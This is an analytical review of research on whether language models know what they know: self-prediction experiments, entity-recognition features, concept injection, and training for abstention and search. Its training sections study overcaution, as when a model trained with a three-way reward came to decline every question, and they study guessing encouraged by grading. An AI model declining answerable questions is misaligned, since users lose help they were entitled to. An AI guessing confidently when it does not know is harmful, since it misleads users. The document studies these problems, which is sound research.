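Testing for privileged access can rule out cues that an outsider could read. If a model knows about itself only through such cues, another model given enough examples of its behaviour should predict that behaviour equally well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 70B and three OpenAI models.

Each model had to predict its own output in hypothetical situations. For example, it had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". It also had to predict whether a number it produced would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

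The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both models on datasets not used in training.

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

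Each model was better at predicting itself, so general ability can't explain the difference. More training data didn't remove the difference, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So the model had not simply memorised a description of its earlier behaviour.

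The ability was narrow. Before the training, the models did about as well as a program that always gave the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama's accuracy was 74.5% and GPT-4o's was 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so a model can predict its own behaviour fairly well using only information that an outsider can learn.

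Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would compute its answer, such as "Fuji", in its earlier layers and pick out the second letter in later ones. This fits the failures with long outputs, because a model can't compute a whole story before writing its first word. They didn't test this mechanism, but if it is right, the models had privileged access without needing to represent themselves. Llama could find the "u" in "Fuji" without representing "Fuji" as its own answer. GPT-4o would fail to predict Llama's letter because it would have produced a different word.

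The result therefore suggests that surface cues don't fully explain self-prediction, but it doesn't favour self-representation over a first-order signal. It also concerns what a model would say, not whether the answer would be right. Binder and colleagues propose the same comparison for knowledge, in which one model predicts its own success and another is trained to predict the first model's success. The closest existing test is by Kadavath and colleagues, in which each of two models gave somewhat higher probabilities of success on its own questions than on the other's.

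### Knowledge of language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access in 21 open models (1.5 to 405 billion parameters) without training them to predict themselves. They used pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. They compared the log-probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and they asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

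A model also resembles itself more than any other model, so it might pass this test without introspecting. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random seed used to start training. Introspection would give a model an advantage over the others beyond what similarity predicts.

They found no such advantage. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities statistically significantly better than they matched those of its near-twins. They matched only unrelated models' probabilities significantly less well, with a correlation about 0.03 lower.

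A second experiment tested models on which of two words should come next, using four sets of 1,000 items. Two sets contained nonsense sentences or random words, so on those the models couldn't agree simply by all being right. Again, the model itself had no advantage.

This result is limited because the prompts were about which sentence was better English, not which one the model was more likely to write. A model doesn't need to use its own tendencies to answer that well, just as a person can call a sentence ungrammatical while knowing that they often say it. And since the answers were only weakly related to any model's probabilities, a small advantage for the model's own probabilities over other models' would have been hard to detect. The study is good evidence that asking a model about grammar doesn't reveal its probabilities, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't report them if asked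 directly.

Both studies can be right, because they tested different things. Binder and colleagues trained models to report on their own outputs, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training on questions about language. The studies also used different comparison models. GPT-4o may predict Llama's outputs badly because the two models learned different things from different data, not because GPT-4o lacks access to Llama's internal states. A model very similar to Llama might predict them almost as well as Llama does.

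Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets the two studies similarly. On this reading, a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can because it has access to the concepts it has learned, but neither study shows that it is explicitly aware of its own processing. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with nearly identical models would show how much of this advantage comes from the similarity between the predicting model and the one it predicts.

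### Changing an answer without seeing it

Ackerman's Second Chance Game also tests whether a model can tell what it would answer, but without special training. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, with its earlier answer blanked out. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that this answer was incorrect and instructs the model to choose a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it.

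Models often change their answers when the prompt changes, so Ackerman added a neutral control. In this version, the prompt says that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes a share n of its answers in the control and a share g in the game, its score is

lift = (g − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.5. A model that perfectly avoided its earlier answers would have a lift of 1. Many models had a positive lift, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

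A model could also change its answers more often without knowing what it would have said. Ackerman tested three strategies for doing this on 12 models or model versions, using multiple-choice forms of GPQA and SimpleQA.

- **Choosing at random.** This would give accuracy no better than chance on questions the model had first answered wrongly. Every model that changed its answers more in the game than in the control did better than chance.
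- **Choosing an implausible option.** A model that did this wouldn't favour its second choice from the baseline test. Most models did favour it, but several did not do so clearly enough to rule this strategy out.
- **Adding noise.** This would make the model spread its probability more evenly over the options than it had in the baseline test. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 did so on both question sets, although they passed the other two checks.

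GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose behaviour none of these strategies could explain on either question set.

Still, the models changed their answers more often when they had been *less* certain, which is odd because a model should find an answer easiest to avoid when it can tell exactly what it would say. All the models also changed their answers far less than 75% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among the four options without knowing the original answer.

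The GPT models' success may also have a first-order explanation. Being told that an answer was wrong is evidence about the question, because it suggests that the most tempting option is incorrect. A model could use this evidence to switch from its leading option to the next best without representing the leading option as its own earlier answer. A useful control would be to tell the model that a stranger's hidden answer was wrong. If the model avoided its leading option just as often, we would have no reason to think that it was modelling itself.

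### How models recognise names

Evidence from inside models suggests another mechanism for declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small models from Google's Gemma 2 family and replicated their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the cases in between.

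They then examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men". The same features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name, and the features that did this best were in the middle layers.

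These features also affected what the models did. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, although it normally declined to answer questions about him. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

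*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a later Anthropic study, found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers explain in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that the model has "default" circuits that make it decline to answer. When it recognises something it knows about, other features inhibit these circuits and it answers. Lindsey adds that this recognition seems to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts.

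Separate mechanisms can still influence each other. In the Gemma models, strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally extract facts about it. The model thus computes whether the name is familiar before it finishes retrieving the facts, and the result affects how well the retrieval works.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Models recognise names in their middle layers, before they have computed an answer distribution, which is evidence against the idea that they decline only because that distribution is flat. Recognition looks more like reading a surface cue, but nothing in the spelling of "Wilson Brown" shows that he is unknown, and the name is made of more common words than "LeBron James". Whether a name is familiar depends on what the model has learned, so the recognition feature carries some information about the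 model itself. This access may not be very privileged, however, because another model trained on similar text would probably recognise the same names.

Lindsey suggests that a model could use such a circuit to answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting on its activations. The model may have learned a rule to decline unless the name is familiar, as a receptionist may turn away anyone whose face she doesn't recognise. Recognising a face is evidence of what she remembers, but she can follow the rule without thinking about her memory.

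There is some evidence that the signal serves more than one purpose. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely relative to "no" for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect for unknown ones. A rule that only triggered refusals wouldn't change these answers. But the second effect was slight, and the unmodified model favoured "yes" even for unknown names.

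The main limitation is that the signal reflects whether the model recognises a name, not whether it knows the fact in question. A model may know who Michael Jordan is without knowing his shoe size. Recognising his name is evidence that the model knows something about him, but what epistemic logic calls negative introspection requires the model to register that it doesn't know his shoe size.

The circuit fails when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact asked about. Recognising the name turns off the default refusal, and the model may invent an answer. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to stop a model from declining a question about him that it can't answer. This error violates negative introspection. A model would violate positive introspection if it knew the answer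 but declined the question because the name was obscure.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to the individual answer. In an older Gemma model, they found a feature whose activation before an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It may therefore represent that something is unknown, but not who doesn't know it. Some of its success may also come from distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Testing this would require comparing facts that a model knows and doesn't know about the same person.

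### What would count as self-representation

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The influence must be internal, so the model can't infer the state from text it has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before it reports it, and not merely put the state into words. This last condition separates self-representation from a first-order signal.

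To test for such awareness, Lindsey recorded the activations that represent a word such as "dust" and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before using the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

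If an injection makes a model very likely to write "dust", the model might say "yes" only because it can then mention dust. Lindsey therefore used another prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. The model could then write about dust after either answer, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

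This is some of the best evidence that a model can represent a fact about its own processing, although Lindsey regards the evidence for the fourth condition as indirect. Failure was much more common than success, and models with only pretraining did no better than chance. The experiment also didn't involve knowledge or ignorance. A model that can detect an unusual pattern in its activations might have no comparable ability to detect that it lacks a fact, especially since Lindsey's results suggest that different introspective abilities rely on different mechanisms.

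### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would keep the questions and names the same while changing what a model knows. Researchers could train two copies of a model on invented biographies of the same people. Copy A would learn the birthplaces of half the people and the occupations of the rest, while copy B would learn the reverse. Both copies would see every name equally often. The researchers would then ask each copy for everyone's birthplace and let it decline to answer.

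If the copies relied on surface cues or familiar names, they would decline the same questions, whichever birthplaces each had learned. If each copy mainly declined questions about birthplaces it hadn't learned, surface cues couldn't explain its choices, but either a first-order signal or self-representation still could.

Questions with several right answers would test whether the models react to a flat distribution. Suppose copy A has learned the names of someone's eight children and is asked to name one. It may give each name about the same probability, although all eight are right. If it declines, it is probably reacting to the flat distribution. If it answers, it must be using something else, which could still be a first-order signal, such as how strongly it associates each name with the parent.

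To test for self-representation, researchers would need to find an internal state that distinguishes what a copy of the model knows from what it doesn't, and change that state without changing the copy's probabilities for the possible answers. They would then check whether the copy declines to answer, whether it says it knows the answer, and whether it bets that its own answer is wrong, without having trained it to base any of these responses on that state.

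| Result | Surface cues | First-order signal | Self-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy declines the facts it didn't learn | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| A copy answers when many right answers are equally likely | Depends on how hard the question looks | Not expected if the signal is a flat distribution | Expected |
| Changing the internal state changes all three responses but not the answers | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

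The last result would most clearly distinguish self-representation from the other two explanations, but it would be the hardest to obtain, because changing a state that marks something as unknown can interfere with retrieving the answer, as it did in Gemma.

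## Does training improve self-knowledge or only caution?

Developers can train a model to abstain or search more selectively, whatever mechanism produces those choices. If the trained model gives fewer wrong answers, it may have become better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Or it may only have a higher threshold for answering, and so decline both kinds more often.

A drop in wrong answers can come from better self-knowledge or only from more caution. In run B, the invented model answered fewer unknown items than in run A, but its d′ stayed at about 1.5 because it also answered fewer known ones. If it had still answered 480 of its 600 known items, d′ would have risen to about 2.1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore recommends comparing methods at the same error rate. A method that improves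 discrimination yields more right answers at that rate, while one that only raises the threshold for answering moves the model along its existing trade-off between right and wrong answers.

Training can also change which answers the model knows, so the baseline run has to be repeated afterwards.

### Why grading encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who optimise models for such benchmarks train them to guess.

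On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average if wrong answers carry no penalty, and abstaining scores nothing. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 such questions and guesses on the rest scores about 70, while an equally knowledgeable model that abstains on the rest scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a third of a point, a blind guess scores 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0 on average, so the two models tie. If each wrong answer loses a whole point, the guessing model's score falls to about 40. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for invented answers would hardly alter the overall incentive to guess.

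A training experiment in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument. Two small open models received one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. The share of questions they declined fell to zero, from 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

This incentive acts on the threshold, so better grading may remove many wrong answers without improving discrimination at all.

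### Fine-tuning on what the model doesn't know

R-Tuning is one method for teaching a model to abstain. Researchers ask the model the training questions repeatedly. Where its answers suggest that it is uncertain, they replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on the edited data.

Gao and colleagues compared their own method with R-Tuning on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. With R-Tuning, Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%.

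The paper reports only these overall rates, not separate rates for known and unknown items, but those can be estimated roughly. The same model got 40.0% right after ordinary fine-tuning, which never taught it to abstain. If the R-Tuning version could also have got 40.0% right, it answered about 62% of its known items and declined about 69% of its unknown ones, for a J of 0.31.

The untrained model's J was at most 0.10 because it declined so few questions. The increase therefore doesn't establish that R-Tuning improved discrimination. The untrained model may have had equally good information about its limits but declined too rarely to show it. A fair comparison would have the untrained model decline as many questions as the trained one, using those where its answers had the lowest probability.

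R-Tuning's labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the model. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed label of "I don't know" may then teach a model to deny knowledge it has.

### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes during training instead of using fixed labels. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

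The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstentions score above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

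*TruthRL* reports some evidence on how training changes abstention on known and unknown questions. During training, abstention became less common in groups of sampled answers that contained at least one right answer, and more common in groups that contained none. A uniform increase in caution would have made abstention more common in both. However, one right answer in a group is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, and the questions in each kind of group change as training proceeds.

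Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward can make a model far too cautious. Early in training, the most common type of group that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In one run, the model soon declined every question, so all its responses had the same score and it stopped learning.

Changing the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups. GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, so an abstention reward of −0.9 has the same effect as one of 0. The size of the reward matters in groups that also contain right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting it gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, as expected if the reward sets the threshold for abstaining.

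KARL gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. An abstention gets 1 if the group contains no right answer and −1 if it does. To keep the model from abstaining too early, the first stage of training uses this reward for only half of the questions and a plain right-or-wrong reward for the rest. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all questions.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of all questions. The model declined to answer the rest. All training used Natural Questions. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

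| | Natural Questions: right | wrong | BioASQ: right | wrong | ARC-Challenge: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 81.7 | 18.0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 82.4 | 17.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 80.0 | 10.9 |

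### Does KARL discriminate better?

KARL produced more right answers and more wrong ones than the three-way reward on all three sets, which is consistent with its reward setting a lower confidence threshold for answering. If a model has probability p of being right and the other seven responses in its group are all attempts to answer, answering earns 1 with probability p and otherwise loses 1. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven attempts are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and otherwise loses 1. Answering is therefore better when p > (1 − p)⁷, or when p is above about 0.20, compared with 0.50 under the three-way reward.

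On Natural Questions, KARL and the three-way model seem to differ almost entirely in caution. Gao and colleagues again give only overall rates, so this is based on a rough calculation. It assumes that both models could have answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, as the model with the right-or-wrong reward did. KARL would then have answered 76% of the questions it knew and declined 62% of those it didn't, while the three-way model would have answered 62% and declined 74%. Their d′ values would be 1.00 and 0.94. If the three-way model knew fewer answers than KARL, which is quite possible, it may even have been better at telling known questions from unknown ones.

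The researchers' claim that KARL has a better balance rests on a score called Rely. With T as the share of right answers, U of abstentions and F of wrong answers, the formula is

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT.

Since the three shares add up to 1, this simplifies to T + U(1 − U). The bonus for abstaining is therefore largest when a model declines half of the questions, however much it knows. A model with 30% right answers and 70% abstentions gets 0.51. If 20 percentage points of those abstentions became wrong answers, its score would rise to 0.55. A score that gives points for right answers and subtracts a stated penalty for wrong ones is easier to interpret. On Natural Questions, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points, and lower if the penalty is above that.

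Rewards can also depend on a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model states a probability q of being right, and loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its average loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. A model that gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% loses an average of 0.24 per question, while one that states 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong loses nothing. This reward therefore favours discrimination as well as calibration, and developers can set the confidence threshold for answering afterwards.

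### New subjects and new formats

Trained abstention seems to carry over to new subjects better than to new formats. On BioASQ, R-Tuning was very cautious but still selective. It was right on 81% of the questions it answered, compared with 56% for the untrained model. On ARC-Challenge, it declined 88% of the questions, although the untrained model got 82% of the full set right. R-Tuning was right on 84% of those it answered, so its choices were hardly better than picking questions at random.

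The result was less extreme for Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 45% of the ARC-Challenge questions after R-Tuning and got 96% of the rest right.

The two models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the new format. KARL declined 9% of the ARC-Challenge questions and the three-way model declined 18%, and both got 88% of the rest right. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the three-way model declined 28% and the share it got right fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL's fell by less than two percentage points. Testing the models only on the subject they were trained on would reveal little about such differences.

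### CoBRA: learning what a search is worth

Training a model to search raises a further difficulty, because a model may be unsure of an answer that no search would improve. The survey *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising uncertainty, deciding to search and estimating whether a search is worthwhile.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoBRA*, train directly on the measured benefit. They start with Qwen3-4B and proceed as follows.

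1. They fine-tune one copy to answer without searching and another to search Wikipedia every time.
2. Both copies answer the same 388,702 questions. Each scores 1 for a right answer, minus 0.10 for every search.
3. The difference in score sorts the questions. If the copy without search is right and leads by more than 0.10, the question is better answered alone. If the searching copy is right and leads by more than 0.10, the question needs a search. The rest are "ambiguous".
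4. They fine-tune a fresh copy on the clear cases, so that it learns when to search.
5. In reinforcement learning, this model attempts each question four times without searching and four times with a search. Whichever group has the higher average score gets a bonus, and the other gets an equal deduction.

The paper reports that, on the clear cases, the finished model made fewer errors of both kinds than the model from step 4. Needless searches fell from 24.9% to 16.4%, and missed searches fell from 24.4% to 1.2%. J rose from 0.51 to 0.82, and d′ from about 1.4 to 3.2. A shift in threshold alone can't explain both drops, because it would reduce one error and increase the other.

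But the model may have learned to recognise types of question. Most of the questions better answered without a search came from one dataset, 2WikiMultiHop, and most of those that needed a search came from the other two. In the training pool, a program that searched on everything except 2WikiMultiHop would have a J of 0.49, almost the same as the model from step 4. The finished model scored much higher, but Zou and colleagues didn't check how much of its success depended on recognising the type of question.

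The clear cases also leave out many questions that the model knows. If both copies are right and the second searches once, the difference is exactly 0.10, so the question counts as ambiguous. The "ambiguous" test set consists of such questions, since the researchers removed those that both copies got wrong. Reinforcement learning raised the average number of searches on this set from 0.36 to 1.02. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points, from 92.9% to 96.6%, but the researchers' own penalty for the extra searches was 6.6 points, so the model made worse choices on these questions than it had before reinforcement learning.

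The model's accuracy on the questions better answered without a search also fell, from 67.7% to 58.2%, even though it searched on fewer of them. At most 70% of its answers without a search could have been right, compared with 76% for the copy that never searched. This model could therefore no longer answer some of the questions labelled as known.

On two datasets not used in training, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 54.2%, while the model made about one search per question both before and after training. Without separate error rates, we can't tell whether the model chose its searches well or searched once on almost every question.

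### MetaRAG: matching searches to stated beliefs

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, use the model's own judgement of whether it can answer. At each step, the prompt proposes either searching or answering, chosen at random, and the model reasons about the proposal before deciding. In a separate pass, the researchers ask the same model whether it can answer confidently, and calculate a belief score:

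b = P(Yes) − P(No).

A step is consistent if the model answers when b is positive or searches when b is negative. The total reward is

R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps),

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer thus earns nothing, however well the model's actions matched its beliefs.

This reward is meant to close the knowing-doing gap, but it doesn't directly require the belief to be accurate. A model could become consistent by changing its belief instead of its action. Ablation tests suggest that this is a real danger. When the researchers also rewarded consistency on wrong answers, average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, and searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 per question.

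With MetaRAG's normal reward, the 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the same model trained with GiGPO, a rival method, which got 39.8% right with 1.32 searches. A version of MetaRAG that rewarded the model only for avoiding needless searches got 41.3% right with 1.33 searches, a gain of 1.5 percentage points over GiGPO with almost the same number of searches. The gain may come from better reasoning or better queries, as well as better decisions about when to search.

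In a study by Qi and colleagues, a separate language model judged that 30.1% of MetaRAG's runs ended in a premature answer, compared with 35.6% of GiGPO's. Qi and colleagues do not report the rate of needless searches, and MetaRAG searched more often, so greater caution could explain its lower rate of premature answers.

MetaRAG training hardly changed the study's most direct measure of discrimination, which was how well the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity (a measure based on token probabilities) separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The AUROC was 59.5% before training and 60.2% after. Training with GiGPO lowered it to 58.9%. MetaRAG may have preserved a weak signal and made the model act on it more often, but there is little sign that it taught the model more about its own limits.

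### Is the limit fundamental?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to eliminate errors without withholding many right answers. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts rather than recognising what they don't know.

In the reviewed studies, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of mostly 0.70 to 0.85. A simulated, well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its errors to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or higher. In other work, models learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules but not invented facts, perhaps because a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent.

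KARL reduced wrong answers on Natural Questions from 55.3% to 16.7% while slightly increasing right ones, but the training also taught the model to answer more questions correctly. KARL gave about a quarter fewer right answers than the version that always answered, and 28% of the answers it did give were wrong. If its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, its estimated d′ of 1.00 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, well within the range that Yona and colleagues describe. CoBRA's d′ of 3.2 is far above that range, but it covers only clear cases, which are easier to separate.

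Gemini 4 Carbon, released after their paper, is a more serious challenge. Its estimated d′ on AA-Omniscience is 2.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94, though no baseline run has confirmed the estimate. By the same estimate, it withheld only about 13% of its right answers.

There is a stronger case that language models' self-knowledge is limited now than that it always will be. Yona and colleagues cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, but a model doesn't need to do that to recognise which of its own answers are reliable. They accept that better probes might ease the trade-off, though they doubt that a single internal signal for truth covers every rare fact. The hardest errors to detect are those a model makes consistently and with high confidence, because neither repeating the question nor checking token probabilities reveals them.

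They propose that models express uncertainty instead of choosing only between answering and abstaining. A model that says "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" gives the user a possibly right answer and a warning. The wording should match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, a likelihood that depends only on the model. This goal is useful and more achievable than eliminating errors, but it is weaker than negative introspection. The traveller who is sure that her five o'clock flight leaves at six would meet this goal perfectly, because she would give the same wrong time whenever anyone asked.
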